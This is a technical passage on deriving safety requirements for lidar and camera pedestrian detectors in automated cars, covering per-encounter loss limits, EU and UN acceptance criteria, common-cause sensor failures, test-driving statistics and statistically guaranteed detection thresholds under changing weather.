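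Each detector misses the pedestrian in 250 frames. Detector A's misses are isolated, with two or three per encounter. Detector B finds the pedestrian in every frame of 90 encounters. In the other ten, where she wears a dark coat, it misses her for 25 frames in a row, starting where the car should begin to brake. For both detectors, every false box scores lower than every correct one, so each has an average precision of 0.95.

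| Requirement | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision of at least 0.90 | 0.95, passes | 0.95, passes |
| At most 5% of frames missed | 5%, passes | 5%, passes |
| Person lost for more than 2.2 seconds in at most 1% of encounters | 0%, passes | 10%, fails |

(The 1% only serves the example. A real limit would have to be far lower.)

Average precision can't distinguish the two detectors because it ignores the order of the frames. It also averages over all confidence thresholds, whereas the car uses one. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the same PointPillars network missed between 10% and 35% of cars depending on the threshold, and a requirement on average precision would treat these settings alike. Researchers designed the measure for comparing networks, and it is good for that.

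The share of missed frames at least describes the detector at the threshold it will use, but it gives more weight to people who are in view for longer. For example, a car might wait at a red light for a minute while its detector finds a man on the pavement in all 600 frames. Later, ten people might step into the road, each in view for two seconds, or 20 frames. If the detector misses one of them completely, it has missed only 20 of the 800 frames, or 2.5%, even though it failed to find one of the ten people who stepped into the road.

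The per-encounter requirement counts each of those people once and is the only one of the three that describes what the car needs. It is also the hardest to write, because someone has to decide how long a person can acceptably go undetected.

### Working out the critical time

The car from the previous chapter should start braking 45 metres before a pedestrian standing in its lane. At 50 km/h it needs 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so it can start braking up to 31 metres late, a delay of about 2.2 seconds. At 80 km/h it needs 35 metres, which leaves ten metres, or less than half a second. A single critical time for all speeds would therefore be far too long at 80 km/h or needlessly short at 50 km/h.

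Czarnecki and Kuwajima derive such limits step by step. In their example, a car at 54 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle and plans to brake gently, but can brake hard if necessary. They calculate that a collision becomes possible if braking is interrupted for more than 1.97 seconds in total. After 3.57 seconds, the crash could fall into the highest severity class.

The paper then works backwards from the planner to the detector. The planner stops braking when the tracker reports no vehicle, and the tracker reports none only after several missed detections. At ten frames a second, the detector can't cause a collision in this scene if it misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames of the approach. This holds whether or not the misses are consecutive, because one long interruption of braking is at least as dangerous as several short ones with the same total length. A limit on the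 longest gap alone would ignore the combined effect of shorter ones. In the paper's example, two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds lead to a crash at the same speed as a single one of 2.39 seconds.

They also tested the method on a complete driving system in a simulator, with different settings. Their model predicted that 16 missed frames would be safe. They removed the detections from consecutive frames at the worst moment and ran each test 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17 runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27.

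This is good evidence that a critical time exists for a given car and scene, and that engineers can calculate a cautious estimate of it. The change from safe to unsafe took only four frames. But the test covered only one scene, with a stationary obstacle, and a pedestrian who walks out from behind a van may be too close to allow any delay.

### What the per-encounter requirement must still define

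Mori's dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), covers the remaining questions in separate chapters on which classes a detector should distinguish, which objects are relevant, and which attributes it should report, such as position and speed.

The first step is to define which people are relevant, because the requirement covers only people within braking distance. If only those already in the lane count, the requirement leaves out a child on the kerb. If everyone who could reach the lane in time counts, most encounters on a busy street will involve people who never step off the pavement. When these people are easy to detect, good overall results can obscure failures to detect those who do step into the road.

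A track in the wrong place can be as bad as no track. Hawkins allows a position error of 1.2 metres for a stop sign. With the same error, a detector could report a pedestrian at the edge of the lane as being on the pavement.

The Tempe crash shows why the requirement should also cover an object's speed. Uber's system detected the woman well before the impact but mispredicted where she was going, so the encounter might have met a requirement that limited only lost targets.

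The requirement must also be paired with one that limits false tracks, since a detector could avoid losing anyone by reporting people everywhere. The test recordings also need to include people who return no lidar points, whom the public benchmarks leave out.

A company that supplies only the detector can't promise a limit on lost targets, because the tracker and the car's speed also affect the result. The safety case by Czarnecki and Kuwajima, which builds on earlier work on perception by Salay and colleagues, has separate levels for the vehicle, the driving system, the integration of the detector, and the detector itself. With these levels, the critical time belongs to the integration level, and the supplier only has to meet a limit on missed frames in an approach, which it can test on its own.

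### Requirements that fall out of date

A limit on missed frames holds only for the design engineers derived it from. If the manufacturer fits a lidar that sweeps 20 times a second instead of 10, 19 frames last half as long. If the manufacturer changes the tracker's deletion rule or raises the vehicle's top speed, the old limit may be too strict or too loose, and the detector's test report will not show the error.

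Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, studied "requirements debt" in the Swedish car industry. They use the term for requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date, and that cause more work the longer a company leaves them. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025.

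They describe several ways it builds up. In what they call semantic drift, developers retrain the network and the written requirements no longer match what it does. Software updates arrive faster than the test team can check them, so a backlog forms. Sensor upgrades change range or resolution, but not every document that relies on the old figures is updated. Nobody writes down the accuracy and delay expected of new functions, such as predicting a pedestrian's path. One engineering manager also told them that tests which once came only from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, are now "fine-tuned for each and every country", so a company may have to maintain several versions of the same requirement.

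The account is plausible, and the lidar example suggests how easily the problem could happen. But the interviews don't show how common it is or whether it has ever led a car to fail to detect someone. The quotations also don't fully support some of the categories. For the testing backlog, Saeeda and Abraham quote an interviewee who says only that new software can make the same hardware behave differently.

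### Networks without an object list

Saeeda and Abraham also found that old requirements can contradict newer end-to-end designs, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering or a planned path. If the network outputs no boxes, there are no detections or tracks to evaluate, so average precision and the share of missed frames can't be measured.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, tried to specify limits for a model of this kind. Alpamayo R1, from their employer Nvidia, takes camera images and outputs a path of 64 points with a short written explanation, for example that it is slowing for the vehicle ahead. They gave it 1,996 recorded driving clips, each in its original form and in eight versions degraded by noise, fog or a change in brightness.

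For each type of manoeuvre, they looked for the strongest noise at which the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one grew by less than 15%. Across all clips, the limit was a noise level of 50. For passing, right turns, stop signals and intersections, it was at least 70, the highest level they tested. They conclude that one limit for all situations is too crude.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also examined how severe the errors were when degraded images changed the model's explanation. At stop signals, 11.8% of these cases fell into the two bands with the largest deviations, against 2.9% in lane keeping. The situations that tolerated more noise therefore did not have the mildest errors, and they propose that developers specify both a noise limit and a severity rate for each situation.

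The case for two numbers is convincing, but the differences in noise limits are less so. The 95% interval for lane keeping runs from 10 to 70, which is the whole range tested. The 15% rule also allows more added error in manoeuvres that the model already performs badly. The model's error on clean images was 1.31 metres in lane keeping and 3.11 metres in right turns, so the rule allows an extra 20 centimetres in lane keeping and 47 in right turns. Errors on clean images were also large for stop signals and intersections.

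Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that failures at stop signals and intersections are rare but serious. By their own counts, the explanation changed in about 25% of the degraded clips at stop signals and 36% at intersections, against 26% in lane keeping. These figures cover fog and brightness changes as well as noise, but they don't indicate that failures are rarer at stop signals and intersections than in lane keeping.

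Average path error has the same weakness as average precision for protecting pedestrians, because a path that moves half a metre towards a person can have the same error as one that moves half a metre away. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they had no data on collisions or near misses and used their severity bands as a proxy for real harm.

The per-encounter requirement adapts better because its critical time is based on how long the car can go without braking. Developers can therefore apply the requirement directly to the car's behaviour, by limiting the share of encounters in which the car fails to respond to a person for longer than the critical time. Testing this doesn't require an object list, but it does require a simulator or a test track, because recorded footage doesn't change in response to the car's braking.

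ISO states that its 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to specific AI methods, so its rules on deriving requirements should apply to such a network too. But developers no longer have a limit they can test on the detector alone, and when the car doesn't brake, they can't easily tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or misjudged what to do. The written explanations may help a little, since in the Nvidia study paths deviated 5.3 times as far when the explanation changed as when it stayed the same. However, the size of the change in wording didn't indicate the size of the deviation, and an explanation that omits the pedestrian doesn't prove that the network missed her.

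## From an acceptable accident rate to a limit on lost targets

The 1% limit on lost pedestrians in the last chapter was only an example. Developers can defend a limit only if they derive it from the risk that people will accept from the whole vehicle. The derivation involves three different numbers.

The acceptance criterion applies to the vehicle and represents the absence of unreasonable risk, for example at most one death in ten million hours of driving. Developers argue that the vehicle meets the criterion by showing that it reaches a validation target, such as 30 million hours driven without a death. A performance target sets a limit for a single element, for example on the share of dangerous encounters in which the lidar and its detector may lose a pedestrian. ISO 21448 uses the term "performance target" without defining it.

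Developers can derive a validation target from the criterion with statistics alone. To derive a performance target, they also need to know how the car is built and where it drives, because the lidar can be allowed to lose more people if a camera detects them.

The ISO standard covers acceptance criteria in clause 6, before the search for triggering conditions in clause 7 and the test strategy in clause 9. This order makes sense because a team that chose its criterion after seeing the results could set it at whatever level the car had achieved.

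### How much risk is acceptable

Abbaspour and colleagues name four principles behind acceptance criteria under ISO 21448. Only two of them, "globally at least as good" and "positive risk balance", involve comparing the automated function's risk with that of a competent human driver or the system it replaces. Their claim that the four principles ensure the function is no riskier than that driver or system is therefore too strong.

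"Globally at least as good", often shortened to GAMAB from the French, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. For a driverless taxi, that would be a taxi with a driver. The main objection is that the result depends on which drivers the new system is compared with. Suppose that drunk or distracted people do a tenth of all driving and cause half of all deaths. A car that matched the average for all drivers would then cause deaths at 1.8 times the rate of sober, attentive drivers.

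A positive risk balance means that the new system prevents more harm than it introduces. The balance can be positive even if the system makes one group safer and another less safe. For example, automated cars might cut deaths from 100 a year to 60. If the 100 were 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians, and the 60 are 30 of each, pedestrian deaths have risen by half. A lidar that loses people in dark coats could cause such a shift, and it would not be visible in the total.

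The third idea, best known from British safety law, is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A developer has to keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. Of the four ideas, only this one would oblige a company to add a cheap radar to a car that is already safer than a human driver. However, it gives no figure for a detector to meet, and what it requires changes with the price of parts. The company that would have to pay for the radar is usually also the first to judge whether it is worth the money.

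The last principle, minimum endogenous mortality, caps the extra risk to any one person at a small fraction of the natural death rate at the age when that rate is lowest. Unlike the comparisons of totals, it protects individuals, but it leaves out benefits, so it could in principle rule out a car that saved thousands of lives.

A manufacturer can combine these, for example by using the human accident rate as a ceiling and then asking what further reduction is practicable. That seems better than relying on any one alone.

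### What the law asks for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition is close to "globally at least as good". The regulation also gives missed detection as an example of the functional insufficiencies that the manufacturer must deal with.

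Under the regulation, manufacturers define acceptance criteria and derive validation targets from them. The Commission gives a figure only in a footnote, where it suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, "could be considered" for bringing automated vehicles to market. The figure is based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU.

In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024), Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre stress that this is only an example, and say that manufacturers may instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use injuries or collisions. The choice of unit affects how strict the limit is. At an average of 40 km/h, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in 400 million kilometres, but at 100 km/h it is one in a billion. A motorway shuttle would therefore have to be two and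 a half times as safe per kilometre as a city bus to meet the same hourly limit.

Ciuffo and colleagues also point out that the footnote's figure of 10⁻⁷ doesn't account for how well competent and careful drivers perform, which the regulation asks manufacturers to consider where data exist. The figure is probably too lenient by that standard, because the accident data include all drivers.

Besides this average, the Commission sets rules for particular scenes that contain no probabilities. At speeds up to 60 km/h in town or on rural roads, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h.

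The rule for someone who suddenly enters the vehicle's lane is more revealing about detection. At 50 km/h, a vehicle with belted passengers must avoid the collision if the person steps out at least 1.41 seconds ahead of it, provided that the person was visible for 0.72 seconds beforehand. The Commission's figures match the formula

time = v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the speed, β is braking at 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds to start braking, and τ is 0.3 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. At ten frames a second, 0.1 seconds is a single frame. The tracker must therefore have a confirmed track by the time the person steps out, and it has about seven frames in which to get one. A run of misses lasting a second, as in the earlier example with the dark coat, would use up all of that time.

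*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends these rules but not the footnote. It adds requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, and defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies this object, and several of the collision tests use it. A manufacturer whose detector loses crouching children could therefore declare something larger and pass those tests. However, the function must also avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the authority can ask for additional tests.

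On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted United Nations rules on automated driving (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules cover automation from level 3 upwards and require manufacturers to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

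They do this mainly through a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls it the "center of gravity" of the draft and describes evidence from test tracks, public roads and simulation. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers also need an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's life. According to a session report on the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on these elements and on monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass-fail tests.

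The careful driver is a general concept, and manufacturers have to explain how they apply it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed text that lets them either model a reference driver or describe how a careful driver behaves, without presuming that either approach is better. In the running example, a manufacturer could argue that a lidar that loses a person in a dark coat on an unlit road is no worse than a careful driver, who might also notice her too late. But a careful driver would also slow down when unable to see far ahead, which the car won't do if it doesn't detect that its lidar is losing people.

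The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. For the Forum's November session, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a guidance document that covers the structure of the safety case.

### From deaths per hour to losses per encounter

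The 10⁻⁷ can serve as the starting point for an illustrative derivation. The other numbers in it are invented. Suppose a car has one critical encounter with a pedestrian per hour, meaning that it will hit her unless it responds. Suppose also that losing her always kills her, and that lost pedestrians may use up the whole criterion. The permitted probability of losing her is then

10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 1 encounter per hour = 10⁻⁷ per encounter

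or one encounter in ten million.

The limit depends on each assumption. If only one loss in five is fatal, it rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷. But the criterion also has to cover deaths from broken hardware, cyberattacks and every other kind of crash. If lost pedestrians may account for only a tenth of the deaths it allows, the limit falls to 10⁻⁸ when every loss is fatal. The encounter rate may be the hardest assumption to estimate, because it depends on what counts as critical. A team that includes everyone near the kerb might count 50 encounters an hour, nearly all of them harmless, and would then need to use a much lower chance of death per loss.

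No detector is likely to come near one loss in ten million by itself. Engineers therefore combine sensors. Suppose the car has a lidar and a camera, each with its own detector and tracker, and brakes if either channel reports the pedestrian. The car loses her only when both channels do. If each loses her with probability p and their losses are independent, the joint probability is p², so

p² = 10⁻⁷, which gives p ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁴

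Each channel may lose at most one pedestrian in about 3,200. This limit is still demanding, but it is about 3,200 times looser than the limit for the pair.

The result depends on the rule for braking. If the car brakes only when both channels agree, perhaps to avoid stopping for bushes, it loses the pedestrian whenever either channel loses her. Adding a camera under this rule therefore makes lost targets more common. The channels' probabilities of losing her add up, so each channel must lose no more than one pedestrian in 20 million.

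It also depends on independence. Suppose that 1% of the losses in each channel have a cause that strikes both at once, such as fog. (Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor.) The joint probability is now

0.01p + (0.99p)² = 10⁻⁷, which gives p ≈ 10⁻⁵

Each channel may lose only one pedestrian in 100,000, which is about 32 times stricter than before. The shared causes account for 99.9% of the remaining joint losses, so making the channels better at everything except fog would barely reduce those losses.

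| Share of losses that strike both channels | Permitted losses per channel |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

When the share is about 1% or more, cutting it by a given factor relaxes the target by almost the same factor. Knowing this share is therefore as important as knowing how often each channel loses someone.

### What blinds lidar and camera together

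Shared conditions can make the calculation wrong even if the sensors don't affect each other. Suppose one critical encounter in 1,000 happens in dense fog. Each channel loses the pedestrian in 10% of encounters in fog and in one in 100,000 encounters in other conditions. Averaged over all encounters, each channel loses the pedestrian about 1.1 times in 10,000, which is within the limit of 3.2 in 10,000 for independent channels.

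Suppose that within the fog the two channels fail independently, so that both fail in 1% of foggy encounters. Over all encounters, the joint probability is 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. That is 100 times the permitted 10⁻⁷, although each channel comfortably met its target. The losses coincide only because the same encounters are difficult for both channels.

The sensors do have different weaknesses, which is why combining them helps at all:

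| Condition | Lidar | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Hardly affected | Loses contrast beyond the headlights |
| Low sun ahead | Some extra noise | Glare can hide the person |
| Dense fog or spray | Weak echoes and false points | Low contrast |
| Dark coat at night | Weak echo if the cloth also absorbs infrared light | Little contrast with the background |
| Parked car in front of the person | Few or no points | Little or nothing visible |
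| Mud on a shared window | Blocked | Blocked |

Darkness and low sun mainly affect the camera. Fog and spray affect both camera and lidar, because water droplets scatter lidar's near-infrared light much as they scatter visible light. Radar works better in fog and spray, so adding a radar gives more protection than adding a second lidar. A parked car that hides a person from one sensor also hides them from others mounted in the same place, at least if those sensors rely on light.

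The dark coat is a less certain case because some black dyes reflect infrared well, so a coat that looks black to a camera can be bright to a lidar. Other black dyes absorb both visible light and infrared. A manufacturer would have to measure real clothing to know how often the camera and the lidar lose the same person.

The camera detector's much better score for bicycles on nuScenes is some evidence that the sensors complement each other. But the derivation depends on how often both sensors miss the same person, which can't be worked out from separate scores for each sensor.

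The best-known evidence against assuming independence comes from ordinary software. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without working together. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. The explanation, that some inputs are difficult for everybody, probably applies to neural networks too, but the programs were too different from neural networks for the experiment's numbers to apply.

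Learned detectors may share training data and components as well as difficult inputs. If a company trains its lidar and camera networks on the same recordings, and those include no wheelchair users, neither network has learned from an example of a wheelchair user. Both networks may run on the same computer and pass their bounding boxes to the same tracker. Many designs merge the sensor data before detection, so they have no separate channels and the square root doesn't apply.

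A team can measure shared losses by running both detectors on the same recordings and counting the people whom both lose. If labellers mark people from the lidar points and camera images, however, they will overlook anyone who appears in neither, and the count will omit those losses. An independent view, such as footage from the drone that Cui and colleagues used, would avoid this.

### How much driving it takes

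Once developers have a limit, they need to know how much testing would show that the car meets it. Suppose a car loses the pedestrian with probability α in each encounter, and that encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a loss is (1 − α)ⁿ. If the team wants to rule out a car as bad as α, it must test until such a car would have only a small chance, δ, of getting through without a loss:

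(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − α) is negative. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. To show that the car loses people in less than 1% of encounters, the team needs 299 encounters without a loss. For small α the formula is close to 3/α, so a limit ten times lower needs ten times as many encounters.

By the same formula, a few successful runs prove little. Ten test-track runs without a collision rule out only failure probabilities above 26%.

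For driving time, the corresponding calculation uses a rate λ per hour. If deaths occur independently at that rate, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so

T ≥ −ln δ / λ

With λ at 10⁻⁷ and δ at 0.05, T is about 30 million hours. One car driving day and night would need roughly 3,400 years, and 100 cars would need 34.

The team would also need luck, because a car whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour has only a 5% chance of completing 30 million hours without a death. Even a car ten times safer would have about a one in four chance of at least one death in that time. If one death occurs, the team can continue the test, but it would need about 47 million hours in total to support the same claim.

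Collecting the hours after the cars are sold is also slow. Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. If each is driven 3,000 hours a year, one year's registrations would accumulate 4.5 million hours annually and take nearly seven years to reach 30 million. The manufacturer would probably update the software many times in that period, and hours driven with an old network don't automatically count as evidence for a new one.

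A five-second recording at ten frames a second contains 50 frames, but they all show the same person in the same coat and light. Counting them as 50 independent trials would make the evidence look up to 50 times stronger than it is. This matters for KITTI and nuScenes because they contain few separate recordings.

Some hazards need much less test driving because several other things must go wrong before anyone is hurt. Annex C of ISO 21448 gives the example of an emergency brake that activates for no reason, which could cause the car to be hit from behind. Suppose, with invented figures, that the criterion is 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. Another car is following closely in one out of 20 cases of needless braking, its driver fails to react in time in one out of ten of those, and one collision in 50 causes an injury. Only one case of needless braking in 10,000 then injures anyone, so the criterion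 allows one case of needless braking per 1,000 hours. The team can show that the brake meets this limit with 3,000 hours of driving without needless braking.

Fewer of these filters apply to a lost pedestrian, because a critical encounter by definition already has someone in the car's path. The filters also may not be independent. If drivers who follow closely are also the ones who react late, multiplying 1/20 by 1/10 understates the danger.

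### Avoiding 30 million hours

Setting separate targets for each channel seems to reduce the testing needed. If the lidar and camera are independent, each needs about 9,500 encounters without a loss to support a limit of one loss in 3,200 encounters. At one encounter an hour, that takes 9,500 hours. A stricter limit of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 hours, which is still only a hundredth of the original figure.

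The saving depends on the assumption about shared losses, though, which the team also has to support. To show by counting that no more than 1% of lidar losses are shared, the team needs 299 lidar losses, none of them shared by the camera. At one loss in 100,000 encounters, that takes about 30 million encounters, which again means 30 million hours.

Driving in fog or using dark clothing can collect losses faster, but the share found there will differ from the share in ordinary driving. Physical arguments about the sensors can also help, though they are most convincing for causes that someone has thought of. Splitting the target between channels is therefore worth doing for the design, but it proves much less than the short test times suggest.

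Ciuffo and colleagues call this approach real-world testing with "analytical decomposition". They require that the system's architecture give grounds for expecting some independence between the individual insufficiencies, and that the hazard arise only when all of them occur together. They refer manufacturers to Annex C of ISO 21448 for more detail. They also describe two simulation-based approaches.

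In one approach, the team simulates scenarios many times with varying parameters and a statistical model of the sensors' weaknesses, then weights each scenario by how often it occurs. This lets the team simulate an almost unlimited number of hours, but the result is only as good as the sensor model, as the authors acknowledge. If the model draws misses independently from frame to frame when real misses come in runs, it will produce far too few of the long gaps that cause the tracker to delete a track. The team could then wrongly conclude, even after a billion simulated encounters, that the car almost never loses track of anyone.

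The second approach replays whole recorded trips through the current software to estimate how many collisions would have happened. Because the lidar points are real, replays keep the real pattern of misses, and they let a team test a new network on old drives. The team can also search the replays for near failures and simulate variations of them. However, the recorded cars and people don't react when the new software brakes earlier or later than the old version did, so the estimate becomes less reliable the more the two versions differ.

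### Dividing the loss rate by condition

Weighting scenarios by frequency is an application of the law of total probability. If the conditions don't overlap and cover everything,

P(loss) = Σ P(loss | condition) × P(condition)

The table applies this to the lidar channel, whose limit in the derivation with 1% shared losses was ten lost targets per million encounters. The figures are again invented.

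| Condition | Share of encounters | Losses per million in that condition | Contribution per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary rain | 9.5% | 30 | 2.9 |
| Heavy rain | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| All encounters | 100% | | 9.7 |

The channel narrowly passes. Heavy rain accounts for more than half of the losses but occurs in only one encounter in 200, so the team can focus on heavy rain when improving the detector or restricting the operational design domain.

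Now suppose the share of encounters in heavy rain is really 2%, with the dry-weather share adjusted to match. The total rises to about 25 per million, two and a half times the limit. It exceeds the limit only because the estimate of exposure was wrong, since the lidar and its network are unchanged and every measured loss rate was correct.

This mistake is easy to make. A weather service could confirm that it rains heavily for 0.5% of driving time, but the formula needs the share of critical encounters that happen in heavy rain. That share could well be higher if people hurry across the road with their hoods up. It also differs between cities, so a total calculated for Madrid doesn't hold in Bergen.

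An error in the share of encounters in heavy rain affects the total most. Moving one percentage point of encounters from dry weather to heavy rain adds ten losses per million, while moving it to ordinary rain adds only 0.3. The team therefore needs the most accurate estimate for the rarest condition, for which it has the least data. If it observes 1,000 critical encounters and five are in heavy rain, the estimated share is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. At 1.2%, the total would be nearly 17 losses per million, so the team can't tell from 1,000 encounters whether the channel passes.

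Accident statistics don't easily fill this gap. Ciuffo and colleagues note that breaking crash data down by the conditions of a particular operational design domain isn't simple, that databases record severity differently, and that there are few records of the worst crashes. They also warn that simply adding up residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions when the dangerous cases are rare and unusual. Weighting the risks by frequency addresses part of that concern if the weights are right.

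Testing each condition separately can also take more work than testing them together. To show no more than 1,000 losses per million in heavy rain, the team needs about 3,000 encounters there without a loss, which it could stage on a track. To show no more than two per million in dry weather, it needs 1.5 million, five times the 300,000 needed for an overall limit of ten per million. A sensible team would allow more losses in dry weather, where the limit takes so many encounters to show, and demand fewer in heavy rain. Three separate claims at 95% confidence also don't guarantee 95% confidence that all three are true, because the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 15%.

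The formula also omits undiscovered triggering conditions. Developers therefore need staged encounters to measure known weaknesses and ordinary driving to check the formula's total.

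## Whether a performance bound holds under another condition

The last chapter added up losses over dry weather, rain and heavy rain, using a separate rate for each. Encounters in heavy rain are few, so developers want to reuse their dry-weather results. Statistical methods can turn a test result into a guarantee about a detector's errors, but the guarantee covers only data like the test data.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

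A detector can make fewer false detections by rejecting boxes whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If a team tries 100 thresholds on the same recordings and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that low error count is partly due to chance.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The team sets a limit α on the error rate and an acceptable probability δ of being wrong. It then computes a p-value for each threshold, using recordings held back from training. The p-value is an upper bound on the chance of a result this good if the true error rate were above α. A threshold passes if its p-value is at most δ.

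Suppose α and δ are both 5% and the team has held back 1,000 frames. With a strict threshold, 3% of the accepted boxes in the average frame are wrong. The p-value is below 0.01, so this threshold passes. A looser threshold gives 4% and a p-value of about 0.2, so it fails. Although 4% is below the 5% limit, a detector just over the limit could easily do as well by luck.

The team starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones and stops at the first failure. Because it fixes this order beforehand, the chance of approving a bad threshold stays at or below δ, however many thresholds there are. If R(τ) is the true error rate with the chosen threshold τ, then

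P(R(τ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

This bound holds for any network, but only if the held-out frames and the frames on the road are independent draws from the same distribution.

Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, use a related method, conformal risk control, for camera detectors. It picks the highest confidence threshold for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ) / (n + 1) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

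Lᵢ is the loss on image i, for example the share of its objects that the detector misses. The last term uses the worst possible loss, 1, for the next image.

If no losses occur in the calibration images, this method can support a limit of 1% from 99 images, whereas Learn then Test needs 299 for 95% confidence. But this method's guarantee is weaker, because it holds only on average over repeated calibrations. A manufacturer calibrates once and installs the result in perhaps 100,000 cars, so Learn then Test seems the better fit.

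### Correcting for a change of conditions

Neither guarantee holds when road conditions differ from those in the recordings, but statistical methods can correct for some differences. Suppose 5% of the held-back frames show rain, but rain makes up 20% of the frames in use. The team can weight each rain frame by 4 and each dry frame by 0.84. This restores the guarantee if only the mix of inputs has changed and the team knows by how much.

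Reweighting does not help if the team has no rain frames or if rain changes what a pattern of lidar points means. Ten points in the lane might nearly always come from a vehicle in dry weather but often come from spray in the wet.

A bound can also be corrected for the worst case by adding the total variation distance between the two conditions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. When losses lie between 0 and 1, a change of conditions can't raise the error rate by more than this distance. If the distance is 0.3, a limit of 1% becomes 31%, which is valid but too high to be useful for a car. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) adds that the distance is unknown in practice.

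That leaves testing in the new condition.

### A test for lidar detectors

Patel and Jung (2026) designed and tried out such a test in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. Their car detector combines four PointPillars networks trained from different random starting points. It outputs a detection only if at least three of the four propose overlapping boxes.

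Two indicators measure uncertainty. The spatial indicator is one minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes, so it rises when the networks place the car in different positions. The existence indicator is one minus the networks' average confidence, where a network that proposes no box counts as zero. If three networks give confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the fourth proposes no box, the existence indicator is 1 − 2.4/4, or 0.4.

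The test limits the share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts in a frame, averaged over frames. A frame with no accepted detections counts as zero.

Patel and Jung choose a threshold with Learn then Test in one condition and use it unchanged in another. There they compute a 95% confidence interval for the wrong share and compare it with the limit:

| Outcome | Where the interval lies | Example with a limit of 1% |
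|---|---|---|
| Applicable | At or below the limit | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| Not applicable | Above the limit | 1.5% to 4% |
| Not determined | On both sides of the limit | 0.6% to 1.9% |

If no threshold passes in the original condition, there is nothing to transfer.

Patel and Jung transferred thresholds between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the KITTI and nuScenes data sets, each in both directions. "Far" meant beyond about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 metres on nuScenes, the median distances of the detections. Each data set had its own four networks, so a change of data set also changed the detector. They treat the transfer between data sets as a control to compare with the other two.

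Before computing any outcomes, they set limits of 10⁻², 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. They also set two looser limits, 0.05 and 0.1, to explore where the test would give clear results.

### What happened to the thresholds

No threshold passed at 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻³, selecting one takes at least 2,995 frames without a false acceptance, more than any condition had. With the other three limits, two indicators, eight transfers and five random divisions of the data, there were 240 outcomes. Counted in frames, 168 of them were either applicable or not applicable. (The five divisions reuse the same recordings, so these are far from 240 separate experiments.)

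At 10⁻², the spatial threshold failed most clearly when moved from nuScenes to KITTI, where it was not applicable in any of the five divisions. Among the transfers between distances, near to far on KITTI failed in one division, and far to near on nuScenes failed in three.

No transfer between clear weather and rain failed at the limit of 10⁻², but this is weak evidence because there was often no threshold to transfer. For the spatial indicator, no threshold passed in rain in any of the five divisions, and none passed in clear weather in three of them. At the exploratory limit of 0.1, transfers into rain and into far distance failed in at least four divisions for at least one indicator, while the reverse transfers always succeeded.

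Thresholds that still met the 10⁻² limit after a transfer accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. Most of this loss comes from the limit, since thresholds chosen and used in the same condition accepted a median of at most 33%. The spatial threshold moved from KITTI to nuScenes met the limit by accepting almost no detections.

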